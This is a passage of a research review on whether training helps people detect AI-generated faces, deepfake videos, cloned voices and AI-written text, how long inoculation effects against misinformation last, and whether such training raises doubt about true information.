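Some of the two methods' advice conflicts. Geissler and colleagues' tips list glossy skin as a warning sign, while the advice in DISCERN-AI is to disregard smooth skin. Lessons on errors teach people to suspect odd-looking faces, but Dawel and colleagues found that oddness is more typical of real faces.

Each piece of advice may be right for the kind of image it was based on. Kamali and colleagues speculate that waxy textures are easy to see in portraits from systems such as Midjourney, a different kind of generator from StyleGAN, although they did not measure how much that clue helped. Problems arise when people apply the advice to other kinds of images. Someone who looked for flaws to identify StyleGAN portraits would tend to reject photographs of real people with crooked teeth, and someone who had learned to distrust average faces could not use that lesson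 on a picture of a broken bridge.

Dawel and colleagues state that training people to find errors "has proven largely ineffective". This fairly describes Gray and colleagues' results for ordinary people and Bray and colleagues' trial, but not Geissler and colleagues' two trials, in which a few illustrated tips about errors in everyday scenes raised detection by about 13 points each time.

The effect of practice also varied widely between trials. Geissler and colleagues' participants did not improve after practising on ten images with feedback, whereas Dawel and colleagues' participants improved greatly after about 100 labelled faces. The number of examples may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people got feedback on 128 faces and did not improve during the task. Dawel and colleagues also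 had participants rate the six qualities that matter, and used faces from a single generator, which are more alike than Geissler and colleagues' mixture of scenes. No trial has tested these explanations separately.

### When the generator changes

Training in spotting errors teaches people the errors of particular generators. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that clues such as an odd ear or a second pupil can disappear with a software update or a differently worded prompt. Scammers can also discard images that contain errors, as Dawel notes in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. This training therefore works best against carelessly made fakes.

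People without training already identify images from newer models less accurately. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data summary by Das from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that American adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 54% of the time. *Can You Trust What You See?* cites a study by Högemann and colleagues that found the same pattern in pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The 17-point drop that Das reports is larger than the gain from Geissler and colleagues' best lesson. The two figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a few years of progress in image generation can outweigh a good lesson.

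Only Chen and colleagues directly tested whether lessons on one generator's images help people spot another's. Their lessons used StyleGAN3 faces, and their tests also included faces from its predecessor, StyleGAN2. Across the whole experiment, people caught 78.3% of the StyleGAN3 faces and 50.5% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Chen and colleagues concluded that the skill did not carry over well.

Their figures can be read more hopefully, because those averages include the round before any training, when the gap was already 31.7 points. Working back from the gap in each round, detection of StyleGAN2 faces rose from about 36% to 59% after the first session, and detection of StyleGAN3 faces from about 68% to 84%. Some of the rise reflects greater suspicion, since people also rejected more real faces. Even so, d′ for StyleGAN2 rose from zero to about 0.45, as large a gain as for the generator used in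 the lesson. StyleGAN2 faces remained harder to detect because they were harder from the start, and the researchers who originally collected them had avoided obvious flaws.

However, this was an easy case of carry-over, because the two generators are closely related and learned from the same collection of photographs. Geissler and colleagues provide a little more evidence. They made most of their example pictures with DALL-E 3, then tested people on a mixture that included Midjourney images and fakes that had spread widely online. The gain on that mixture suggests that tips about errors can work across generators of the same period, but it does not show that they work on later ones.

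Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions of a face may stay useful for longer than visible errors. A generator that stops drawing extra fingers still learns from averages, and there is no obvious reason for its faces to stop looking typical. Similar impressions were useful for two successive generators, StyleGAN2 in the Southampton results and StyleGAN3 in the Australian results. But these generators are closely related, and Dawel and colleagues say the clues may shift with other systems.

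Training in overall impressions may also fail if the person making the images knows about it. StyleGAN generates faces at random, but most people now make images by typing a description, and they can ask for a lopsided nose, a bored expression and a badly lit snapshot. If the generator follows the request well, the face will no longer be average, attractive or polished, and a viewer who has learned to associate those qualities with AI will take it for a photograph.

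None of the researchers set out to test a lesson on the generators released since 2025. Geissler and colleagues used DALL-E 3, Midjourney and fakes already in circulation, Kamali and colleagues used systems from 2024, and all the trials that taught overall impressions used StyleGAN. Images from newer generators are not always harder to spot. In Kim and Kim's test, untrained people caught most of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 by their painting-like look. But no one has shown that a lesson helps people with images that they now identify only 54% of the time.

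An organisation that needs a few reliable checkers may do better to choose people who are especially good at detecting AI faces and train them than to train everyone. Gray and colleagues' lesson on errors helped super-recognisers as much as it helped ordinary people. Super-recognisers should have gained less if they were already finding the errors for themselves, so they probably rely on something else. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), a press release from the University of New South Wales, reports the psychologist James Dunn's suggestion that some people may be especially good at detecting AI faces. Dunn wants to find out what they notice and whether others can learn it. Even after training, the super-recognisers in Gray and colleagues' side-by-side test still got about one pair in three wrong.

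Both kinds of lesson are easy to revise. Geissler and colleagues note that anybody can add new errors to a list of tips without rebuilding software. But somebody first has to find errors that the latest generators still make often enough to be worth teaching, and there are fewer of these each time the generators improve. Dawel and colleagues' method requires less work from the trainer, because participants learn the differences for themselves from labelled examples. In principle, a new set of faces would be enough to update it, provided people can still see some difference between synthetic and real faces.

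## Whether training carries over to deepfake video, cloned voices and AI-written text

Lessons on AI-generated images teach features of particular pictures, and those features change as the generators change. Lessons on manipulation techniques, such as fearmongering or citing fake experts, should stay useful for longer because they concern methods of persuasion. A speech that blames a minority for a country's problems uses the same technique whether a politician gave it or a generator made it. People who have learned to recognise the technique in headlines should therefore recognise it in a deepfake.

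*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that people found deepfakes about as believable as misinformation in text or audio. This fits the argument that training can carry over to deepfakes, since lessons about written claims would help much less against video if video were especially convincing.

The argument fails, though, when a realistic fake contains no technique to recognise. Some New Hampshire voters got a phone call, in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's 2024 presidential primary. *Bad News* covers impersonation, but knowing that impersonators exist does not help anyone work out which calls come from them. People who have learned to associate manipulation with outrage may even trust a calm fake more.

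Training people to spot manipulation techniques could help more against scam calls than against a forged confession, which can deceive people without pressuring them. A fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice usually still has to ask for money and hurry the victim, and people can learn to treat that pressure as a warning sign.

### General lessons tested on deepfakes

Few experiments on deepfakes have tested general lessons of this sort. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues did so in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Before watching a video, some participants read tips on questioning news sources and spotting fabricated news. The tips had almost no measurable effect, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade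 political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, information about deepfakes and reminders to think about accuracy worked slightly better, but they weakened the deepfakes' effects only somewhat and only in some cases.

The most direct comparison comes from a small Egyptian study, *The effect of media literacy on misinformation and deep fake video detection*. One group of highly educated adults attended a lecture on misinformation in general and how to check for it, another attended a lecture on deepfakes, and a third had no lecture. All 204 participants then judged a fake Facebook post and a deepfake video. The results suggest that the lectures helped people detect fakes. But this was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Both test items were also fake, so the lectures could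 have just made people more suspicious in general.

Kang and Valadez's meta-analysis of 24 deepfake experiments draws on more evidence, but it also covers only reactions to fakes. As summarised by von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025) in *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it found that media literacy made viewers less likely to find deepfakes credible and less willing to share them. The size of these effects depended on the type of literacy and the topic of the video.

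### Lessons about deepfake video

Most other trials have taught people about deepfakes directly. They can show whether a teaching method works on a new subject, but not whether playing a game about fake headlines helps protect people against fake videos.

*Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* describes a preregistered experiment with 297 people. One group watched a video that warned about deepfakes, then showed and analyzed weakened examples. The control group had an unrelated task or lesson. Everyone then classified ten clips as real or deepfaked, and the inoculated group was more accurate by 0.625 standard deviations.

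The published 95% confidence interval for that figure, 0.61 to 1.32, cannot be right. It should extend about equally far on both sides of 0.625, and with 297 people in two similar groups it should run from roughly 0.39 to 0.86. The printed numbers make sense if they are in clips instead of standard deviations. Their midpoint is 0.97 clips. Scores on a test of ten either-or questions typically have a standard deviation of about 1.5, and 0.97 divided by 1.5 is close to 0.625. The width of the interval also fits a sample of this size. The inoculated group therefore probably got about one more clip right out of ten.

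A gain of ten percentage points is worth having, but Shykula and colleagues' untrained viewers scored lower by about the same amount on deepfakes from recent generators than on older ones, although the two tests used different clips. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the gain came from catching more fakes, trusting more genuine clips or both.

The researchers found that people felt better able to recognise deepfakes after the video, and they infer that this confidence partly explains the improvement. They did not vary confidence separately, so people may have felt more able because they had learned something.

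Three other trials mixed genuine videos with deepfakes. In *Investigating the effects of an educational infographic and cognitive load*, 229 people judged 12 political videos. Those who had seen an infographic about deepfakes were more accurate and had a more realistic idea of how they compared with other participants. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, tested a brief lesson on 1,361 people in Switzerland using high-quality deepfakes. They found no overall effect, but people with prior experience of deepfakes or higher media literacy benefited more. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues, in *Fälschungen feststellen*, gave some of their 391 participants a list of detection strategies, which changed how they watched the videos but did not make them more accurate.

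| Trial | People | Lesson | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* | 297 | Inoculation video | 10 clips | Higher, probably by one clip in ten |
| *Investigating the effects of an educational infographic and cognitive load* | 229 | Infographic | 12 political videos | Higher |
| Holmes and colleagues | 391 | List of strategies | Short videos, half of them fake | No higher |
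| Vogler and colleagues | 1,361 | Brief literacy lesson | 10-second clips | No higher overall |

Only the two smaller of the four trials found gains. As with the pooled studies of media literacy, chance and selective publication may have exaggerated these gains. But the lessons also differed. The inoculation video worked through examples, while Holmes and colleagues' participants read a list. Geissler and colleagues found that tips about images worked best with example pictures beside them. A trial that gave the inoculation video to a sample as large as the Swiss one would help separate these explanations.

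Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, gave Americans a warning about deepfakes, tips on identifying them, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection. The video format increased people's belief in their own AI literacy the most. A week later, detection was still high "across the board". If that includes people who never saw the tips, the second test cannot show that the tips were still working.

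*Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) found that two kinds of inoculation, a text and a game, made deepfakes less credible to people and made them more willing to debunk the deepfakes and look for information. A third of participants read the text, which described the threat and characteristics of deepfakes, a third played the game, in which they tried to identify deepfakes, and a third had no inoculation. Each person then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or Donald Trump opposing them. The study did not test whether participants could tell deepfakes from real videos, although it has received attention as evidence that inoculation helps people spot deepfakes.

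None of the six groups in this design watched a genuine video, so it is unclear whether the inoculated participants would have doubted any clip of a politician, real or fake. Showing half of them a real speech by the same politician would have tested this.

The experiment found a limit to inoculation. People who watched a deepfake that conflicted with their own views agreed more with the disinformation in it. The fakes misrepresented the other side's position, and people may readily believe that a politician they oppose holds an extreme view. Zhang, in *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, also reports that the researchers had expected the game to work better than the text, but both helped.

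### Cloned voices

People can pause a video to inspect a hand, but on the telephone they must judge a voice while following what the caller wants, so training against cloned voices would have to teach a skill they can use quickly.

In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried to teach 30 native Mandarin speakers in their twenties and early thirties to tell human speech from AI-generated speech. The researchers recorded three people and cloned their voices with GPT-SoVITS, a free program. Participants judged 297 sentences as human or AI-generated, listened for about 12 minutes to longer recordings labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 more with new wording. They were poor at telling the two apart before the training and only minimally better after it.

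The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. After training, the brain responded differently to human and synthetic speech, starting about 55 milliseconds into the response. Yang and colleagues conclude that the auditory system picks up differences that listeners cannot yet use, and that better training might teach them to. Their acoustic measurements support the first claim, since the rhythm of the synthetic speech differed measurably from that of the human speech. But everyone took the training, so the change in brain activity may have come from hearing the same voices for nearly half an hour beforehand. Participants also made no judgements during the training and got no feedback. Whatever its cause, the change in brain activity would not by itself help listeners recognise a fraudulent call.

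Practice at judging recordings may help more than listening alone. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements of recordings, including fakes from 138 speech systems, and became more accurate over successive rounds. The study did not test a lesson, however, and the average person judged only about 20 recordings. Overall, people have become worse at telling real speech from fake. Their accuracy on fakes has barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on genuine recordings has fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Those rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish the two, of about 1.21 earlier and 0.92 now. People caught only 61% to 66% of the fakes from commercial systems and from those built like large language models, compared with 75% to 77% of those from older designs.

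*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes an earlier experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of deepfakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Short lessons on particular cues have improved detection modestly. A habit of checking who is calling should carry over to cloned voices better than skill at hearing fakes, because hanging up and calling the supposed relative on a known number works however good the clone is. None of these voice trials tested that habit.

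### AI-written text

The most encouraging result comes from a study of AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to read 17 pairs of short passages and pick the one in each pair that a human had written. The researchers took passages from a collection of Czech writing in many genres, had GPT-4o continue each one in the same style, and paired about 100 words of its continuation with the human original. One group learned after each pair whether they were right, and the other saw only their total at the end.

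People who got feedback became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their performance. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. General suspicion cannot explain the difference, because every pair contained exactly one AI-written passage.

By contrast, Geissler and colleagues' participants got feedback on ten images and learned nothing. One possible reason is that the Czech readers started with mistaken ideas about AI writing, including how rigid its style would be and how easily it would read. Feedback can correct such ideas quickly, as Dawel and colleagues argue for faces, but it can do much less for a person who notices no difference between human and AI-made material. No trial has compared texts, faces and scenes in this way.

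Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people received brief instruction before a test with English texts. Lists of cues, worked examples and labelled pairs all improved scores, but only the improvement from worked examples was statistically significant. GPT-3's writing was harder to detect than GPT-2's. The Czech trial used one version of one model, from May 2024, at the setting that makes its wording most predictable. Readers may have learned patterns specific to that model's writing, and nobody tested them on another model.

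Learning to detect AI writing can help a teacher avoid accusing a student unjustly, but it offers less protection against false claims. A picture known to be synthetic is no longer evidence that something happened, whereas a claim in an AI-written article may be true or false, as in any other article. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants identified text as generative AI's most immediate and persuasive risk. General lessons have the best chance of carrying over to AI-written text, because most already teach people to judge written claims, and the advice to check other sources applies whoever wrote the text.

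### Influence after people recognise a fake

All this training assumes that people who recognise a fake will disregard it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested that assumption in three preregistered experiments with 673 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which John Carter, an invented local official, admitted to taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by filming one actor and swapping in another's face. They also used the unaltered recording and a control version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession.

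Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", and others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 34 to 48 people in each group.

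| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | – | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the genuine recording. The specific warning removed a little over three-fifths of the deepfake's effect, measured relative to the control video. The general warning did almost as well, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It also lowered belief in the genuine confession.

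Some of the remaining influence came from people who did not believe the warning, but Clark and Lewandowsky found that the video also influenced people who accepted it was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning accepted this, yet their average rating of Carter's guilt was still 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. More than half of the 52 cited the video to explain their verdict. In the third experiment, an AI-generated vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and half of the 30 people who knew the confession was fake still relied on it.

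The effect may be weaker than this, for two reasons. Carter is fictional, so some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. The group that "knew" the video was fake also appears to include people who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a confession is probably fake, but possibly real, has a sound reason to rate the man as slightly more likely to be guilty.

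Warnings might also work differently from a person's own judgement. Most of those who thought the video was fake cited flaws in the footage, and fewer mentioned the warning. Training people to spot fakes themselves might therefore weaken a fake's influence more than a warning does, but these experiments included no training. Attacking the credibility of the person in the video does not seem to help, according to *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which used a deepfake of a witness accusing somebody else of a crime.

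Studies that use real politicians avoid the problem of the invented official. Hameleers and colleagues showed American participants either a genuine address by Nancy Pelosi or a deepfake in which she seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch version, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Petrova reports that viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among the politicians' own supporters. Fact-checks made people believe the deepfakes even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

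These results are group averages, so they do not show that the same people who rejected the video also lowered their opinion. Viewers who were unsure may account for much of the fall. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 802 people, in which a deepfake that viewers rated as hardly credible still worsened their view of the politician. Von Sikorski and Hameleers also describe earlier work in which the least plausible deepfakes damaged politicians most. If that holds generally, recognising a fake protects a reputation least when the fake is easiest to recognise.

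The damage to Pelosi and Buma largely faded within a week. Participants had seen the clip once or twice in a survey. For the Americans, a second viewing increased the damage without making the video more believable. In an election campaign, voters might see the same fake many times, or see it the day before they vote.

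## How long the effects last

Most of the trials described so far tested people only on the day of the lesson, so they cannot show whether the effects last until someone meets a fake outside the study. Researchers have studied fading most closely for inoculation, and the developers of *Bad News* did most of that work. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, found that effects consistently did not last long unless people repeated the training or took regular tests. Few of the studies it covered had any follow-up, and the one that examined fading most closely was a study of *Bad News*.

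### Five experiments over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans. The experiments compared a text, a game and a video, and some participants received a booster (a repeat or reminder) about ten days later. The table shows each treated group's advantage over a control group, in standard deviations.

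| Treatment | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be chance) | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| 30-second video (last of three experiments) | 0.30 | Not tested in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The inoculation text protected a single belief, that climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change (the right answer is 97%). On the first day, the petition alone cut the average estimate from 84% to 80%, while people who had read the inoculation text beforehand raised theirs from 85% to 92%. Later groups read the petition on the day of their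 test, so the experiment measured whether the earlier inoculation still protected them against newly encountered misinformation. After 29 days, a little over a third of the original protection remained. However, the treatment included a message about the scientific consensus, so people may simply have remembered that message.

Some participants read the same text again after about eight days. Their advantage on day 29 was 0.48, compared with 0.28 for people who had read it once. A second reading may help, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

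The result for *Bad News* is harder to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for the effect after nine days runs from just below zero to 0.50, so the game may have lost its whole effect or kept almost two-thirds of it. The researchers had planned for 220 people in each group but ended up with about 135. They analysed only ratings of misleading posts, so the results don't show whether players were still more suspicious of honest ones.

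The other three experiments used a video about emotionally manipulative language. A 30-second version worked as well as the full version of nearly two minutes. Viewers rated how manipulative ten social media posts were. The researchers chose each post at random from a pair that told the same news story, one with manipulative wording and one without. The score therefore reflects how well people notice manipulative wording, and an anonymous reviewer warned in the published *Peer Review File* against confusing this with detecting misinformation.

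In the last of these experiments, people who had seen the video once still had an advantage of 0.23 on day 29, about 78% of the effect on the first day. Others had watched a second video around day nine. The advantage was 0.25 for those who saw the original again, 0.26 for those who saw a video that only warned about manipulation, with emotional music, and 0.44 for those who saw a video that calmly explained the technique again. Based on the published figures, that last group's lead over people who saw only the first video is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Maertens and colleagues describe this group as keeping 100% of the original effect, but 0.44 is about 1.5 times the 0.30 measured on the first day.

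The paper gives two different answers on how long a video works without a booster. The researchers write in the abstract that video inoculation can remain effective for a month, but in the discussion that its effect lost significance within two weeks. The experiments differed in when people rated posts. Where the effect lasted 29 days, everyone had also rated posts immediately after the first video. In an earlier experiment, separate groups rated posts on the first day and two weeks later, so nobody in the later group had practised.

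### When the test is part of the training

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) showed people an inoculation video and tested them 48 hours later. People who had also taken a test straight after the video were better than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, by 0.42 standard deviations. For people who took only the later test, the difference was 0.01. They found much the same with a game. They also showed some participants unrelated videos alongside the training and found no sign that these weakened its effect, which counts against the idea that people forget the lesson because of what they watch next.

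If a short test after training preserves the effect, many follow-up studies have measured the effect of training plus a test, a combination people rarely receive outside a laboratory. Someone who sees a 30-second advertisement about manipulation, for example, does not then rate ten posts for a researcher. But the finding also suggests an inexpensive improvement, because a lesson or game can easily end with a quiz.

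Regular testing can also keep an effect going for months. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, participants played either *Bad News* or Tetris and then rated headlines. With regular tests, the effect of *Bad News* on ratings of fake headlines was stable for at least three months. In a second experiment without regular tests, it faded over two months until it was no longer significant. A third experiment found no evidence that the lasting effect came from participants remembering their earlier answers or from the high share of fake headlines in the test.

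*Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020) reports average ratings of fake headlines on a seven-point scale. In the experiment with regular tests, *Bad News* players initially lowered their ratings by 0.53 points more than Tetris players did, and the difference was still 0.53 three months later. Without regular tests, it shrank from 0.42 to 0.15 over two months. Those players had taken a test on the first day, so one immediate test does not seem to preserve the effect for that long.

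Repeated testing also affected people who had received no training. Over the three months, the control group, who played Tetris, lowered their ratings of fake headlines by 0.27 points, about half the effect of the training game. Without a control group, that drop would have looked like an effect of the training.

### The shape of the decline

The text about climate science gives the best view of how quickly an effect fades, because each person took only one test after the treatment. Suppose that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day. The effect after t days is then

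d(t) = 0.74 × e^(−kt)

where k is the daily rate of loss. To get from 0.74 to 0.38 in eight days, k has to be about 0.082, which means losing about 8% of the remaining effect each day and half of it every eight and a half days. By day 29, only about 0.07 would be left. Maertens and colleagues found 0.28, four times as much. Between day 8 and day 29, the loss was only about 1.5% a day, so people seem to forget quickly at first and then more slowly.

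The evidence for this slowing is only suggestive. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on day 8 runs from 0.21 to 0.56. If the true value was 0.56, the same calculation predicts 0.27 on day 29, almost exactly what the researchers found. If it was 0.21, the prediction is 0.01. The day-29 figure is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.47. A curve with a constant rate, fitted to all three results, comes within little more than one standard error of each.

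Maertens and colleagues call the decline exponential, meaning that most of the loss comes early. Strictly, an exponential decline is the constant-rate curve above, which fits their three results less well than a curve that flattens out. A constant rate fitted to all three results would leave about 0.2 after a month and almost nothing after three months, whereas with a flattening curve, a modest effect could last much longer. The experiments stopped at 29 days, before the two curves would have separated clearly.

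A trial of *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation, was better designed to measure how the effect changes over time. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, tested each participant once, on a randomly chosen day between 0 and 30. The game's effect was 0.76 in the first ten days (interval 0.04 to 1.47), about 0.28 in the next ten and 0.31 in the last ten. The two later effects were not significant.

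That pattern is consistent with a flattening curve but is weak evidence for it. The trial recruited 8,525 people and kept 3,805 after exclusions, but the degrees of freedom imply that the figure for the first ten days is based on only about 46 people, and the figures for the last ten days on about 125 people across five groups. Some people played the game again around day ten, and their advantage over the control group in the last ten days was 1.13, larger than the game's initial effect. A booster is unlikely to be that powerful. People who played twice did not do significantly better than those who played once, so the trial does not support the researchers' conclusion that boosters are important.

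### Motivation or memory

In McGuire's theory, a sense of threat motivates people to resist persuasion. If the theory is right, protection fades when people stop feeling threatened, so a booster should renew the warning.

The alternative is that inoculation works like other learning. People store the lesson, recall it when they meet something similar, and gradually forget it. If so, a booster should repeat the content. The two accounts are compatible. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the 2025 paper, pointed out that the work usually cited for the memory account presented memory as an addition to threat. Maertens and colleagues combine the two in a model in which motivation helps people remember the lesson and memory mainly determines how long the effect lasts.

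To test the model, the researchers gave participants a 12-question quiz on the content of the treatment and asked them to rate statements about, for example, whether thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the treatment changes memory and motivation, how closely each is associated with resistance to misinformation, and how much of the treatment's effect the two together could account for. Memory was consistently the strongest predictor.

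The researchers assigned the treatment at random, so they can say that it improved memory, but they did not randomly assign how much people remembered. A careful person will probably remember more of a video and also judge posts more carefully, even if remembering the video does nothing for their judgement. People in the control group had no inoculation to remember, so a low quiz score largely reflects being in that group. The results are compatible with the memory account, but they don't show that improving someone's memory would make them harder to mislead.

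After 29 days, people who had read the climate text were still harder to mislead than the control group but no more motivated to resist misinformation, so extra motivation cannot easily explain why the effect lasted. Capewell and colleagues randomly assigned whether people took the immediate test, and found that taking it strengthened both their memory of the lesson and the effect itself.

The boosters gave mixed evidence for the memory account. The second round of *Bad News* clearly improved players' memory but had no significant effect on their ratings of fake posts. In the video experiment, watching the original again improved quiz scores slightly more than the calm explanation did (0.66 points against 0.54), but the calm explanation improved people's judgement of posts far more. Perhaps the quiz gave credit for remembering details of the original video, such as its examples, that viewers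 do not need in order to recognise the technique elsewhere. The quiz was also a rough measure because its questions agreed poorly with one another, and this would tend to hide part of memory's role.

The warning video was not a fair test of the motivation account, because it did not raise motivation. Banas doubted it could have worked, since people who feel threatened still need something to think through. Maertens and colleagues accepted the point.

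### Who is left at the end

By the end of the month, 48% of participants had dropped out of the climate experiment, 47% out of the *Bad News* experiment and 60% out of the last video experiment. These losses make small effects harder to detect, and the people who stay may differ from those who leave. In the two-month *Bad News* experiment, 57% of the original participants followed the news closely, compared with 68% of those who finished. The average age was 53 in the last video experiment and 46 in the other two, which had recruited people to match the same national age profile.

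Dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between treated and untreated groups, so comparing those groups on the same day is reasonably safe. Comparing different days is riskier, because the people who stayed may have gained more or less from the start than those who dropped out. The 78% figure for the video, for example, compares the effect among 5,703 people on the first day with the effect among the 2,220 who stayed.

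The researchers also excluded people who failed a check on whether they had taken in the treatment. That is reasonable for studying how memory works, but a public campaign also reaches people who barely notice it, so its average effect would be smaller, both on the same day and a month later.

One reviewer objected to calling a month "long-term". The researchers replied that in memory research the term covers anything beyond a few seconds. They also wrote that more than five boosters would very likely make the effects last for many months, but none of their experiments tested this.

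Fewer studies have followed up other kinds of training, and many of those also tested people immediately after it. Guess and colleagues had people rate headlines right after reading Facebook's tips, and Geissler and colleagues had them judge images right after the lesson. Both studies may therefore overstate how much of the effect would last without the practice those tests provided. The table lists the follow-ups for all kinds of training, with effects in standard deviations unless otherwise noted.

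| Training | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation text on climate science | 29 days | 0.28 of 0.74 |
| *Bad News*, one later test | 9 days | 0.24 of 0.78; may be chance |
| *Bad News*, tested at once and then left alone | 2 months | About a third; may be chance |
| *Bad News*, tested regularly | 3 months | All of it |
| *Bad Vaxx* | 11 to 20 days | About 0.28 of 0.76; may be chance |
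| Inoculation video, no immediate test | 48 hours | Nothing measurable |
| Inoculation video, immediate test | 29 days | 0.23 of 0.30 |
| Facebook's tips, United States | Some weeks | 0.05 of 0.15 rating points |
| Facebook's tips, India (online) | Some weeks | Nothing measurable |
| Bihar school course | 4 months | 0.26, against 0.32 several weeks after the course |
| Illustrated tips on AI images, first trial | 2 weeks | 5 of 13 percentage points; may be chance |
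| Illustrated tips on AI images, repeat trial | 2 weeks | 8.6 of 12.6 percentage points |
| Southampton's training on AI faces | 20 days | Accuracy still better than chance |
| Tips on deepfakes (Huang and Hu) | 1 week | Detection still high, possibly among untrained people too |

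## Whether training makes people doubt true information

Most of these follow-ups measured only whether people still resisted false or manipulative items, not whether they also doubted true ones. Scepticism can mean rating a true headline as slightly less accurate, losing trust in newspapers, scientists or other institutions, or rejecting a genuine recording, for example by deciding that a real video of a politician is a deepfake. These changes don't always occur together. In the experiment by Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, people who saw many false headlines trusted the news less but rated individual headlines no differently. Trials of warnings and lessons have mostly found that people rated individual headlines as less accurate but trusted the news no less.

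Researchers often explain such doubt with Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* describes experiments in which researchers made people suspicious of whoever was sending them messages. Those people caught more false messages but also wrongly rejected more true ones. A lesson on deception could have the same effect if it makes people suspicious without teaching them what to suspect.

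### Lower ratings of true claims

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in autumn 2022. Participants saw two posts in a mock Facebook feed. Some read fact-checks, others media-literacy tips and others news coverage of misinformation, either in a common form or in one the researchers had redesigned to cause less doubt. Everyone, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

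The table shows how far each kind of post lowered belief, as estimated in the paper's regressions. "None" means no statistically significant change.

| Posts | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | None |
| Fact-check of the claim alone (redesigned) | −0.37 | None | −0.29 | −0.16 |
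| Tips on spotting fake news | −0.14 | None | None | None |
| Tips on spotting biased news (redesigned) | None | −0.10 | None | −0.16 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | None | −0.13 |
| The same, noting that misinformation is rare (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 | None | −0.14 |

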